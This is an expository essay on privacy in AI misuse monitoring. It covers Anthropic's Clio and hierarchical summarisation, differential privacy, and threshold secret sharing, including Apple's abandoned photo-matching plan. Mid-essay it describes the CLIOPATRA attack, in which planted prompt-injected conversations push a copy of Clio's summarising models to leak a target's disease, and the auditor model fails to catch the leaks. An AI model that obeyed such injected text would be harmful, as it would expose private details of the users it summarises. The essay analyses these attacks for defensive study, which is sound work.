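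A companion tool helps with the next stage by summarising one account at a time. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe how Anthropic built it for the version of Claude that can operate a computer. An instruction to click a button on a website might come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which fakes interest in advertisements. To tell them apart, the tool works in stages:

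1. A model reduces each exchange, which may include hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and screenshots, to a structured summary of a few hundred tokens.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report includes a harm rating and cites the exchanges that support it.
3. A reviewer reads the report. If it seems to show a violation, the reviewer reads the cited prompts and a random sample of the user's other prompts.
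4. If the reviewer confirms the violation, Anthropic can warn or ban the user.

The random sample is a useful safeguard because the model chose the cited prompts to support its own conclusion. Staff compared summaries with the originals and judged 96% accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to assess harm. The tool also caught misuse that nobody had listed in advance, including attempts to buy ingredients for explosives. Apart from the activity of known testers, the worst behaviour it found in early use was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

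The two tools complement each other but treat privacy differently. Clio starts with many people and narrows down, while hierarchical summarisation starts with one person's activity. Hierarchical summarisation therefore skips the pattern tier, and software examines each user's record before anyone has grounds to suspect that user. Staff see only what the software flags. Sumers and colleagues apply the same access rules to the summaries as to the original text. This is sensible because a report on everything a person did in a month could reveal more than any one conversation.

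By 2025 Anthropic was also using this method to look for harmful cyber activity, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). Another Anthropic report describes cases of misuse, including an operator who ran influence networks for several clients. Anthropic credits Clio, hierarchical summarisation and its classifiers with helping it detect, investigate and ban the accounts involved, but doesn't specify which tool raised the first suspicion in each case. Anthropic's general description, *Threat Intelligence*, lists tips from partners and public information as other starting points for investigations.

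Anthropic has published more about who may look than about when they may look:

| Step | What Anthropic has described | What these descriptions leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a group | Analysts can use its title, size, growth and concern score | What makes a group suspicious enough to open |
| Reading conversations | Designated staff read them by hand in a secure environment | How many they may read, and whether they see the account holder's name |
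| Deciding | People investigate, and a group alone never triggers automatic action | How much evidence they need, and whether a second person must agree |
| Acting | Warnings or bans | How many of the accounts that staff examined were innocent |
| Keeping records | For its most capable models, a log of every access to stored business conversations | Whether the same log covers Clio's safety runs |

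The first and most important gap is that Anthropic has not published a trigger for moving from a group to its accounts. Its staff may follow an internal rule, but from outside the step looks like a judgement by trained people. Users can't tell whether staff would open a group about tax avoidance as readily as one about malware.

### What other providers have published

OpenAI also studies conversations without having researchers read them. Its *How people are using ChatGPT* says that automated tools categorised the messages. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* adds that software removed personal information before AI models classified more than a million conversations. The researchers could run only pre-approved queries in a secure environment, which returned results only for groups of at least 100 users.

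Anthropic has not published the equivalent minimum for Clio. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on attacking the system, gives a group of fewer than 50 chats as an example of what Clio would drop. OpenAI's approach also differs in starting from categories, which makes its counts easier to compare over time but makes unexpected kinds of misuse harder to find. OpenAI now updates its figures regularly. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) covers a sample of messages from July 2024 to September 2026, all from accounts that individuals generally manage themselves.

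These publications are about research and don't explain how OpenAI gets from a pattern to an account. OpenAI must have some way of doing this, because it bans accounts for coordinated misuse. Anthropic is unusual in having described both versions of one tool in the same paper.

Google has gone furthest in restricting what its own staff can see. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a system in which Gemma, a small model, classifies transcripts from Google's Recorder app by topic. The model runs inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's operator can't inspect. Outsiders can verify that the raw transcripts never leave this environment.

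The system releases only totals, with random noise added. This gives differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect a published result. Adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is a number that sets the strength of the limit. Google's slides for a USENIX conference in June 2026 list ε = 1 per user for the step that finds which topic labels exist, so the factor for that step is at most about 2.7.

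Google's researchers have also built a tool closer to Clio, described in *Urania* (2025). It uses a differentially private method to group conversations and extracts keywords from the groups, so that no single conversation has much influence on the result. Google Research's *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* criticises Clio for relying on a model's instructions to remove personal details, because nobody can state precisely how much protection that gives.

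These guarantees would get in the way of enforcement. Noise that hides one person can also hide one spammer or a small ring of accounts, and totals don't show which accounts produced them. A service could learn from such a system that requests for scam scripts had doubled in a month, but it would need a second system that kept the link to accounts to find out who was sending them.

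## How well do aggregate summaries protect the people behind them?

Aggregate summaries protect people fairly well against a casual reader, but much less well against someone who can add conversations to the data. The usual safeguard is a minimum group size. Clio's research version combines this with instructions telling its models to leave out private details. Google researchers have built an alternative with a mathematical privacy guarantee that holds whatever an attacker adds, but it loses detail and can't reliably single out an abuser.

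### Minimum group sizes

A minimum group size hides each person among others. Privacy researchers call this k-anonymity, which means that anyone who looks for a person in the data should be left with at least k candidates. Clio sets one minimum for accounts and another for conversations, because a busy account could otherwise fill a group by itself.

A minimum group size can fail to protect people even without an attacker. Sixty accounts may all belong to people in one village, which the count alone wouldn't show. Readers can also work out a hidden number by subtraction. In Anthropic's example, 70% of a group of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium, so the remaining one must be high even if the tool withheld that figure. Anthropic treats this as a privacy harm only if it exposes something about an identifiable person or group. The right minimum also depends on the subject,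 since narrowing a group to twenty people who like swimming matters less than narrowing it to twenty who want to leave their partners.

An attacker can do more damage by creating the other accounts in a group. Suppose the tool discards groups of fewer than 50 accounts, and a colleague suspects that Lena Brandt has asked the chatbot how to resign in the middle of a school year. The colleague opens 49 accounts and asks nearly the same question from each, mentioning a Year 9 history class. The group reaches 50 accounts and appears in the results only if Lena asked too, so the colleague can tell whether she did by checking whether the group appears, even if its title reveals nothing about her.

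In practice another teacher might take the fiftieth place, so a serious attacker would want the group's description to give something away as well.

### Clio's own privacy tests

Tamkin and colleagues measured how much private information survives each stage of Clio. Using 5,000 conversations, they had a Claude model, which they call the auditor, score text from 1 to 5. A 1 means the text could identify one person or a very small group, a 2 means it points to a specific organisation or community, and a 3 means it narrows the field to a few thousand people. They counted text scoring 1 or 2 as private.

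| Stage | Share containing private information |
|---|---|
| Raw conversations | About 10% |
| Summaries of single conversations | About 1.5% |
| Group descriptions | None found |

Almost every group description scored 5, and a few scored 4. The auditor also correctly classified 98% of 1,237 test examples, about half of which contained invented private details.

Finding no leaks in 5,000 conversations is good evidence that Clio rarely leaks names and places by accident, but weaker evidence that it never does. Even if each conversation counted as a separate trial, the result would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 1 in 1,700, or 600 leaks per million conversations. Clio publishes summaries of groups of conversations, so the real number of trials was much smaller than 5,000. The test also did not include anyone trying to make Clio leak.

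Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't formally guarantee privacy, because it is hard to prove anything about free text written by a model. They rely instead on several imperfect layers of protection, hoping that one will catch what another misses.

### An attack on a copy of Clio

In *CLIOPATRA*, researchers from University College London, the University of California, Riverside, and Google tested those layers against an attacker. They ran a local copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system, on 1,000 real conversations from the public WildChat collection and added an invented medical conversation as the target. They repeated this for 100 targets. Each invented user had an age, a sex, some symptoms and one of 47 diseases. The attacker knew the age, the sex and one symptom, and wanted to learn the disease.

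The attack extends the colleague's trick. The attacker plants one conversation fewer than the minimum, all worded to resemble what the target probably asked, so the group is large enough to be kept only if the target's conversation joins it. The planted conversations also contain instructions meant to make the summarising models include the target's disease in the group's description, a technique called prompt injection. If no description reveals a disease, the attacker makes no claim.

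| Models running the copy of Clio | Targets for whom the attacker named a disease | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98% |
| LLaMA | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% |

For comparison, a strong model that guessed from the same three facts, without seeing Clio's output, was right for 22% of the targets. The 65% figure applies to Qwen. The attack succeeded much less often with Claude, the model for which Anthropic designed Clio's prompts. Claude's 17% is still serious, because someone who guesses can't tell which guesses are right, whereas this attacker could rely on every answer.

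The attack weakens as the sample grows, since the planted conversations become less likely to land in the same group as the target. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the Claude version revealed the disease of 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. But the researchers argue that a privacy system has to protect every person in the data, including unusual people, and that revealing the disease of even 2% of targets with certainty is a breach.

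The most worrying result is that Clio's last safeguard, the auditor, passed all 163 group descriptions from which the attacker had extracted a disease, and gave more than half of them the top score. Its explanations cited the lack of names and places, and treated age, sex and symptoms as generic. This also weakens the "none found" result in Anthropic's own tests, which came from the same kind of auditor.

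People disagree about whether details such as age and illness count as private. Clio's instructions to its models mention names, locations, phone numbers and email addresses, but not ages or illnesses. A description of a 47-year-old man with lung cancer identifies nobody by itself, but it discloses a diagnosis to a reader who already knows a 47-year-old man with breathing trouble who uses the chatbot. The researchers reply that Clio's designers claimed to protect privacy in a much broader sense. They also ran a test that avoids this dispute, in which the attacker recovered secret access keys from 56 of 100 invented coding requests. Those requests told the chatbot to keep the key exactly as written, which probably made the leak more likely.

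Clio's safety version has neither the minimum nor the auditor, but outside attackers never see its results. The researchers showed that a planted conversation can dictate a harmless-sounding description, so an abuser might still be able to give a group of harmful conversations a dull title that misleads reviewers. They didn't test this, and reviewers who also look at a group's size and growth would have some protection.

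### Anthropic's response and the 2026 audit

The researchers reported the attack to Anthropic, which commented on how feasible it would be and acknowledged the general risk. The company said it was exploring better filters for sensitive content in both the conversation summaries and the group descriptions, as well as tighter limits on who can use Clio.

In August 2026, Anthropic published Clio's group descriptions from its pilot with researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR. Before the release, Anthropic's staff read every description, and the company commissioned an audit from a privacy laboratory at Imperial College London. The auditors had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits. They received a list of harms to look for, including linking a named person to a conversation, inferring a sensitive fact about someone and exposing a company's private plans.

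The testers did not identify anyone, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project with high confidence because the group's description included distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic doesn't count this as a violation, since many unrelated people use the project, but it plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially in future studies.

The testers worked from finished descriptions, so they had no chance to plant conversations. Anthropic considered that attack separately and judged it possible, but with far more effort than the reward would justify. It publishes the dates of a sample only after the study, so an attacker would have to plant conversations without knowing the study's question or which dates it would cover. The planted conversations would then have to be selected in random sampling, form a group, and pass both automated and human review.

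The Cliopatra researchers answer that the audit doesn't rule out their attack. Outside researchers know the design of their own studies, and their acquaintances might too, which removes some of the secrecy that Anthropic relies on. The remaining obstacle is the number of conversations an attacker must plant, potentially millions, though Anthropic has reported that abusers send traffic on that scale. But Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new methods have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99%. That may not mean fewer conversations, since a provider could also make each answer less useful for training.

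A rough calculation suggests that both sides are partly right. Suppose people hold 100 million conversations during the sampling period (an invented figure) and a study samples 250,000, or one in 400. To get 49 planted conversations into the sample, an attacker would need to send about 20,000. At its peak, Alibaba's distillation operation sent that many exchanges in about ten minutes. But the target's conversation must also be in the sample, and planting more conversations doesn't improve its one-in-400 chance. If the attack succeeds 2% of the time when it is, as it did among 100,000 conversations, the attacker's chance of exposing one chosen conversation is about 1 in 20,000. An attacker willing to expose any of several thousand people would have better odds, though the researchers have only tested one target at a time.

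### Differential privacy

Minimum group sizes fail because they depend on who else is in the group. Differential privacy limits what one record can change, whatever the other records are. A program M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Pr means probability, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 0.1, the two probabilities can differ by a factor of at most about 1.1, compared with 2.7 for ε = 1. The term δ is a small allowance for cases that break this limit, and many systems set it to zero or close to zero.

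Programs usually meet this condition by adding random noise. In the example of the colleague's 49 planted conversations, the software could add noise from the Laplace distribution, a standard choice, at ε = 1 before comparing the count with the minimum of 50. If Lena's conversation is there, the true count is 50 and the group appears with probability 0.5. If it isn't, the true count is 49 and the group appears with probability 0.18. The ratio is e, as the formula allows. A colleague who thought the odds were even and then saw the group would be only 73% sure that Lena had asked, instead of certain, as they would be without noise.

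No later analysis of the output can weaken the guarantee, even with a powerful model and plenty of outside information. When a program releases several results about the same data, the sum of their ε values limits the total privacy loss, so designers treat ε as a budget to divide among the steps.

### How Urania uses it, and what it costs

In *Urania*, Google's researchers apply this to chatbot conversations:

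1. A model summarises each conversation, and software turns the summary into an embedding, as in Clio.
2. A noisy version of k-means finds the group centres. Software assigns each conversation to the nearest one.
3. The software adds noise to each group's size and skips groups that fall below a minimum.
4. A model reads a sample of conversation summaries from each remaining group and picks up to five keywords for each from a list of about 200.
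5. The software counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent ones.
6. A model writes the group's title and description from those keywords alone.

The final step blocks most of the Cliopatra attack, because the model that writes the description never sees a conversation. The Cliopatra paper tests the attack on a version of Urania that used disease names as keywords. With ε = 25, precision fell from 100% to between 15% and 51%, depending on the model. With ε = 50, it was between 58% and 100%. Both settings are far too loose for the formula to give a useful guarantee, but the noise still helped at ε = 25. Peter Kairouz of Google, one of the three Cliopatra researchers, also helped build Urania, so the team had an interest in the comparison.

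The privacy protection causes some topics to be lost. Urania ran its system on a public set of chatbot conversations and measured how many of the topics found by a simplified copy of Clio its system also captured. The totals below add up the ε for the group centres, the group sizes, the keyword counts and the keyword list.

| Urania's label | Total ε | Topics captured |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | 91% |
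| Very low privacy | 17 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 5 | 8% |

Even the "high privacy" setting lets probabilities differ by a factor of about 148. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 in the second row to 300 in the last, and the descriptions were often vague. For example, when a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the copy of Clio put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A model comparing the two sets of descriptions preferred Urania's 62 to 70% of the time, but the Urania team suspects that human judges would notice the lost detail more.

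In *SHIP*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) asked precise questions about WildChat, such as how common something was. Answers based on Urania's output were correct only 6 to 7% of the time, compared with 53 to 63% for SHIP, their own differentially private system. SHIP does better partly because analysts give it their questions in advance, which works for known kinds of misuse but not unexpected ones. It also failed to recover long sequences of topics within a conversation, a serious gap for monitoring because the order of steps can reveal an attack.

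The loss of detail shrinks as the data grows, because the noise stays about the same size while the counts increase. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, applied Urania to 2.1 million conversations in which people used Google's Gemini to make or edit images. They kept the total ε to 0.04 or less, with δ at zero, and still obtained about 800 groups, some as specific as "Generating images of people in Brazil jerseys". As an extra precaution, they discarded groups of fewer than 50 conversations. Popular uses are easy to see at this scale, but a scam run from forty accounts probably wouldn't be.

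The 0.04 limit applies to one conversation, and most people have many. For someone with 200 conversations in the data, the limits add up to 200 × 0.04 = 8, which raises the allowed factor to almost 3,000. A teacher who uses the service every day therefore has much weaker protection than someone who tried it once. Urania lists protection for a person's whole history as an open problem.

### Why a private output cannot name an abuser

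Suppose a service wants a program that lists abusive accounts and satisfies differential privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 0, treating each account's entire history as one record. The formula applies to any two versions of the data that differ only in one account, such as K7Q2. In one version, K7Q2 is used to run a scam operation, and in the other it belongs to Lena Brandt, who uses it to mark essays.

Now suppose the program flags the scammer 99% of the time:

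1. When K7Q2 is guilty, the program leaves it off the list with probability 0.01.
2. The formula covers every set of outputs, including the set of all lists without K7Q2. When K7Q2 is innocent, the program therefore leaves it off with probability at most e × 0.01, or 0.027.
3. The program must therefore flag the innocent K7Q2 with probability at least 1 − 0.027, or 97.3%.

The argument doesn't depend on how the detector works, so neither a better model nor more evidence would help. The exact minimum false positive rate depends on what counts as a difference of one record. Urania's definition covers adding or removing a record, so replacing the scammer's history with Lena's takes two steps. The factor becomes e², and the minimum falls to about 93%.

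A service could accept a lower detection rate or a larger ε. If d is the detection rate and δ is zero, the false positive rate is at least the larger of 1 − e^ε(1 − d) and d/e^ε. The table uses the first definition, in which one step replaces an account's history.

| ε | Lowest possible false positive rate when the program catches 99% of abusers | When it catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.9% | 45.2% |
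| 1 | 97.3% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 79.9% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 0.67% | 0.34% |

Under differential privacy, catching even half the abusers at ε = 1 means flagging at least 18% of innocent accounts. At ε = 5 the tradeoff improves, but a false-positive rate of 0.67% still flags about 6,700 of every million innocent accounts, and the privacy guarantee to each user is weak. The conflict arises because differential privacy requires the output to stay much the same whatever any one person did, but a list of abusers is useful only if it depends on what each person did.

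The limit applies to what other people can see, so software can still suspend K7Q2 and notify only its owner without any employee learning anything. If staff need to know which account was suspended, the service needs a second path without a differential privacy guarantee. Analysts can use the first system's noisy totals to choose a topic to investigate without weakening anyone's privacy guarantee, because the choice depends only on those protected totals.

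Opening the records behind the topic is a new use of the data that the first system's ε doesn't cover. The service has to keep those records separately, still linked to accounts or to codes such as K7Q2, and allow access only when a written trigger is met. It can enforce the trigger through staff rules or cryptography that keeps identities locked until the evidence passes a threshold. If investigators open records that include Lena's essays, her protection depends on how much evidence the service requires before anyone looks at her account, and on who is allowed to look.

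## Can identity be locked until a threshold is crossed?

Identity can be locked against most of the people who handle the records. A method from 1979 lets a service encrypt a name so that its analysts cannot read it until a set number of suspicious events have occurred. Biskup and Flegel's scheme for computer logs and Apple's abandoned photo-scanning design both rely on it. The method has held up well, and the difficult disputes have been over the rule that decides which events count and who can change it.

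### Splitting a secret into shares

Secret sharing, a method published by the cryptographer Adi Shamir, splits a secret number into pieces called shares. Anyone with enough shares can recover the secret, but having even one too few reveals nothing about it. The idea comes from geometry, where two points determine a straight line and three points determine a parabola.

Suppose the secret is 5 and the threshold is three shares. The software puts 5 into a formula alongside two numbers that it picks at random, here 3 and 2:

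f(x) = 5 + 3x + 2x² (mod 17)

"Mod 17" means keeping only the remainder after division by 17, so every result falls between 0 and 16. The shares are the values at x = 1, 2 and 3:

- f(1) = 5 + 3 + 2 = 10
- f(2) = 5 + 6 + 8 = 19, which leaves 2
- f(3) = 5 + 9 + 18 = 32, which leaves 15

At x = 0 the formula gives the secret itself, so the software never hands out that value. Someone who holds all three shares can work back to it by multiplying each share by a fixed number and adding the results. The fixed numbers depend only on which values of x the shares came from, and for 1, 2 and 3 they are 3, −3 and 1:

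(3 × 10) − (3 × 2) + (1 × 15) = 39, which leaves 5

Now take away the third share. The holder knows that f(1) = 10 and f(2) = 2, but many formulas pass through those two points:

| If the secret were | The formula would be | The missing share would be |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 + 2x + 8x² | 10 |
| 5 | 5 + 3x + 2x² | 15 |
| 12 | 12 + x + 14x² | 5 |

Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one formula, and all 17 are equally likely because the software chose its numbers at random. A faster computer doesn't help, since the two shares don't contain the answer.

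Real systems replace 17 with a prime number that has dozens of digits or more. The secret is usually a key that encrypts the name. The software can make as many shares as needed from one formula, and any three are enough to recover the secret. This makes the method useful for monitoring, where nobody knows in advance how many suspicious events there will be.

### From a trusted key-holder to a threshold

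In 1997 Michael Sobirey, Simone Fischer-Hübner and Kai Rannenberg described pseudonymous audit, in which software replaced the user names in a computer log with codes before analysing it. A trusted person kept the key for turning codes back into names, to use when there was good reason. The system could not check whether the reason was good. It relied on the key-holder to wait for evidence, and a key-holder might instead reveal a name because a manager wanted to know who had been browsing job adverts.

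Biskup and Flegel (2000), in *On Pseudonymization of Audit Data for Intrusion Detection*, aimed to remove that discretion. They objected to safeguards that were outside the system or controlled by a potential adversary, and instead used technical means to tie unmasking to a threshold. The threshold represents the legal purpose of keeping the log, which is to hold people accountable for breaking the security policy.

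In outline, their scheme works like this:

1. Before anyone stores a log entry, a program called a pseudonymiser compares the event with a list of suspicious ones.
2. The program encrypts the user's name and splits the key with Shamir's method, using a separate formula for each user.
3. In each suspicious entry, it writes a new share where the name would have been.
4. The analyst sees the events without the names. Once one user has produced enough shares, the analyst's software combines them, recovers the key and decrypts the name.

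Suppose Lena Brandt's school ran this on its network with a threshold of three. On Monday she mistypes her password, and the log records the share 10. On Tuesday she opens a folder of exam papers she has no right to see, and the log records the share 2. The school's security analyst now knows that someone has done two odd things but cannot work out who. After a third suspicious event, the analyst could recover her name.

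The scheme gives more severe events greater weight by issuing more shares for them. With a threshold of six, mistyping a password might produce one share and opening an exam folder two, while copying the file that stores everyone's passwords might produce all six and reveal the user's identity at once. The arithmetic stays the same, since a weight of six is six points on one curve.

A count of shares never goes down, because nobody can take back a share once it is in the log, whereas a running total can shrink after quiet days. An employee who mistypes a password every week would reach a threshold of ten in ten weeks without doing anything wrong. Starting a new formula each month would prevent this, because old shares would no longer combine with new ones, but an intruder who works slowly enough would then never reach the threshold.

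The analyst also has to know which shares belong together. If the entries are unlinked, the software must try combinations of them. With 1,000 suspicious entries and a threshold of three, there are about 166 million combinations, which a computer can try. With a threshold of ten there are more than 10²³, which is too many. In practice the pseudonymiser therefore has to give each user's entries something in common, such as a code. This creates a pseudonym tier in which the analyst can follow one unnamed person's suspicious behaviour.

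How long a code should last remains unsettled. Petersen (2018), in *Privacy-preserving storage of enterprise logdata using pseudonymisation and threshold cryptosystems*, built a prototype in which the codes change with time and with use. Petersen left open how the interval between changes affects the detection of odd behaviour, and how often owners could be accidentally identified from their codes.

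Speed doesn't appear to be an obstacle. Flegel built tools that applied the scheme to Unix log files, and concluded from measurements published in 2002 that they were fast enough for large sites. Computing a share takes only a few multiplications. At its peak, Alibaba's distillation operation sent Claude about 35 exchanges a second, and software could issue shares for that traffic with very little computation. Deciding whether each exchange should produce a share would take far more computation, because a model has to read the exchange.

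### Binding data to its purpose

Data protection law generally bars organisations from using data collected for one purpose for another. Usually only a document enforces this rule. Flegel's *Privacy-Respecting Intrusion Detection* (2007) introduces technical purpose binding, a stronger approach in which the construction of the pseudonyms limits what anyone can do with the log.

Flegel, Raabe and Wacker (2009), in *Technischer Datenschutz für IDS und FDS durch Pseudonymisierung*, explain how this would work inside a German company, using two cases. One employee emails internal documents to an outside address, and another reads colleagues' personal files in folders shared by mistake. The company's security software records the type of event, the time, the computer, the user and the program. These records would reveal what both employees did, but they would also show when everyone else starts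 work and how long they spend on the web.

In one design, software encrypts an employee's identity with a random key before storing the record. For a known attack that consists of at least *n* different actions, the software splits the key into *n* or more shares and assigns one to each action. When the employee performs an action, its share is released to the security administrator. Completing the whole attack releases enough shares to recover the key.

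Binding each share to a different action, instead of only counting events, protects a person with one bad habit. Someone who opens the wrongly shared folder a hundred times releases the same share each time, and stays anonymous unless they also do the other things that make up the attack. However, the lock then depends on somebody having described the attack beforehand.

Flegel and colleagues divide the key among several named people for attacks that nobody has described, and those people must agree to combine their pieces. They don't want to use this for every case because people have limited time. If they had to approve each unmasking, the company would need to set the threshold for suspicion disproportionately high and would miss attacks. Petersen's prototype improves on this by having each participant perform part of the decryption. Nobody ever reassembles the secret key, so no one can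 keep it and use it to open the next case.

Flegel and colleagues discuss two gaps in the design. The first is that the pseudonymiser has to process the real identity to hide it. Its keys sit in the computer's main memory, and an administrator with the highest system rights could read them or change the program's settings. Flegel and colleagues say that no available technique prevents this. They respond by keeping the pseudonymiser out of the security administrators' control. They also point out that very few people have such rights, so ordinary workplace controls can cover them.

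The other gap appears when they apply the idea to fraud by purchasing staff, such as a buyer who favours one supplier suspiciously often or keeps placing orders just under the price that requires a check. A company's purchasing system has to store who ordered what, so an auditor who can't read the coded copy might open the original. Flegel and colleagues therefore let auditors see the original records only after an unmasking, and then only those the case needs. A chatbot company has the same problem. It knows its customers because it bills them, and locking their names in the monitoring log does little to protect them if the analyst can look up the request in another database.

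### When the lock opens for the wrong person

The mathematics guarantees that nobody can compute the key from too few shares. This is better than a policy because neither a curious analyst nor a manager who pressures the analyst can get around it. But it doesn't guarantee that the software was right to issue the shares. Flegel and colleagues write that people can be sure of their confidentiality as long as they follow the company's security rules, but that is true only if the software never mistakes an honest action for a forbidden one.

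Suppose an AI company wants to catch distillers like DeepSeek, so it makes every request to grade text against a rubric release one share and sets the threshold at 50 shares in a week. Lena Brandt teaches two classes of 28 pupils, so she crosses the threshold when she marks their essays over a weekend. An investigator then sees her name, even though the cryptography worked as intended.

Somebody has to decide what earns a share, and no proof can check that decision. For their fraud system, Flegel and colleagues want the works council, which represents employees, and the data protection officer to help write the detection rules. A match should amount to the initial suspicion that German law requires before an employer investigates a crime. This is sensible for a rule such as "orders just under the price limit", which a committee can read and argue about. It is much harder with a classifier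 that scores the meaning of conversations, because its actual rule is encoded in millions of numbers.

The lock also does nothing about identifying details in the content itself, such as the mill fire in her pupils' essays.

### Apple's photo-matching design

Apple came closest to using secret sharing for monitoring at a very large scale. In August 2021 it announced a system to find known images of child sexual abuse among photos on their way to iCloud, its online storage service, starting in the United States. Other companies looked for such images on their own servers, where they could read every photo. Apple wanted to learn nothing about a customer's photos until there were many matches. Its published design worked in these steps:

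1. Child-safety organisations such as the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) supply fingerprints of images they have already identified. Apple's NeuralHash software computes the fingerprints so that resizing or slightly recolouring an image leaves its fingerprint unchanged.
2. Apple scrambles the list with a secret key and stores it on every phone, where the owner can't read it.
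3. When a photo is about to upload, the phone computes its fingerprint and attaches a "safety voucher". The voucher holds a low-resolution copy of the photo under two layers of encryption.
4. Apple's server can open the outer layer only if the photo matches an entry on the list. The phone never finds out whether it did.
5. Behind the outer layer is one share of a key that belongs to that account. The key opens the inner layer, but only a server with enough shares can compute it. Apple expected to set the threshold at about 30 matches.
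6. Phones also send occasional dummy vouchers that look like matches, so that the server can't tell how many real ones a customer has below the threshold.
7. Above the threshold, the server opens the low-resolution copies of the matching photos and no others. A separate fingerprint check runs on them, and then an employee looks. If the employee confirms what they show, Apple disables the account and reports it to NCMEC. The customer can appeal.

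Biskup and Flegel's lock hides the name in a pseudonymised log but lets the analyst see the suspicious event. Apple's lock hid the evidence instead, so Apple knew from the beginning whose account each voucher came from but couldn't see what was in it. Hiding the evidence may well be more practical for a company that must know its customers anyway.

Apple claimed that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account was below one in a trillion per year. It had run NeuralHash on 100 million photos that were not abuse images and got three false matches, and on 500,000 adult pornographic images and got none. It then assumed a much higher error rate than it had measured and a photo library larger than any customer's, and chose a threshold that still kept the chance below one in a trillion.

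If one photo in a million matches by mistake, a customer with a million photos has one false match on average. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of 15 or more is about 3 in 10 trillion, which is already below Apple's target, and the chance of reaching a threshold of 30 is far lower.

This reasoning depends mostly on the mistakes being independent. When someone takes twenty photos of the same birthday cake, whatever makes the software misjudge one could make it misjudge several. Independence fails completely if someone produces false matches on purpose. Within two weeks of the announcement, a developer extracted a version of NeuralHash from Apple's existing software. Hours later, another had made a meaningless grey image with the same fingerprint as a photo of a dog. In principle, an attacker who knew some fingerprints on the list could make 30 matching images, disguise them as ordinary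 pictures, and get them into someone's library.

Apple answered that the extracted version was not the final one, that the second fingerprint check ran on its servers, where attackers couldn't study it, and that a person would review the matches before Apple acted against the customer. This is a good answer to fake matches, but it doesn't help someone whose enemy plants 30 real abuse images in their library, since every check would come out positive.

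### The dispute over Apple's plan

Academic cryptographers had reviewed the protocol for Apple, and few critics attacked it. They attacked the parts that the protocol takes for granted.

The most serious objection was that a government could order Apple to add other images' fingerprints to the list. The server recognises whatever fingerprints the list contains, and because Apple scrambled them, phone owners could not tell whether an entry came from an abuse image, a protest poster or a leaked document. Apple replied that it would refuse such orders. It also said it would include only fingerprints supplied by at least two child-safety organisations in different countries, ship the same list to every phone in the world, and publish a short code that customers could compare with the one on their own phone.

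These measures would have made it hard to target one person or to slip in an entry through one compromised organisation. But the published code proves only that everyone has the same list, not what is on it. Critics of Apple's promise to refuse pointed to its record of obeying local law, for example by storing Chinese customers' iCloud data with a company owned by a Chinese provincial government. Such a promise is only as reliable as the company's ability to keep it when refusing would mean leaving a market.

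Critics had a similar worry about the threshold, which Apple had chosen. Apple said it might change the number as it learned more about real error rates, but would never go below what the one-in-a-trillion target required. Secret sharing does offer some protection here. The phone builds the threshold into the formula when it makes the shares, so Apple could not have opened old vouchers by changing a setting on its server. But the phone knows the account's key and Apple writes the phone's software, so an update could have made phones issue new shares with a lower threshold.

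The third objection was that the scanning would happen on the phone itself, so the device would inspect its owner's files on someone else's behalf. Apple limited the check to photos bound for iCloud, and anyone could avoid it by turning off iCloud Photos. Critics answered that only Apple's software imposed this limit, and that once the scanner was on a billion devices, extending it to all photos or to messages would be a small technical step. *Bugs in Our Pockets*, an October 2021 paper by fourteen security researchers including Ronald Rivest and Whitfield Diffie, made this case against on-device scanning in general. Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer of Princeton University, who had built a comparable system, had warned that a government could use it for censorship.

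Much of the disagreement arose because Apple and its critics compared the plan with different alternatives. Apple compared it with scanning on servers, where a company can look at every customer's photos, and its design clearly exposed fewer innocent people than that. At the time, Apple already held the keys to the photos in iCloud and could hand the photos over under a court order. The critics compared the plan with end-to-end encryption, under which only the customer can read the photos, and by that standard it gave others an unnecessary way to gain access.

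Apple postponed the system in September 2021 and told *Wired* in December 2022 that it had dropped it. The same day, it announced an option to encrypt iCloud photos end to end. In August 2023, Erik Neuenschwander, an Apple privacy executive, gave reasons similar to the critics' objections. Neuenschwander wrote to a campaign group that scanning everyone's private data would give data thieves new ways in, and that looking for one kind of content would open the door to bulk surveillance.

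Dropping the plan had a downside too. In 2023, NCMEC received 267 reports of suspected abuse material from Apple and about 1.5 million from Google. The gap is partly because Google runs a search engine and a video site, but it is far too wide for that to be the whole explanation. In December 2024, a woman sued Apple for abandoning the system, because images of her childhood abuse still circulate.

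### Locks that open on complaints

In both the intrusion detection scheme and Apple's, the organisation that wants to unmask people also writes the software that issues the shares. Complaint-based designs give the shares to other people, who each decide whether to hand one over.

Galindo and Hoepman's *Non-interactive Distributed Encryption* describes a building block for locking identity until a threshold is crossed. Many senders each encrypt a text without contacting one another, and the receiver can decrypt a text only if enough different senders have encrypted it. In an ordinary threshold system, by contrast, one sender encrypts a message and several key-holders must cooperate to decrypt it.

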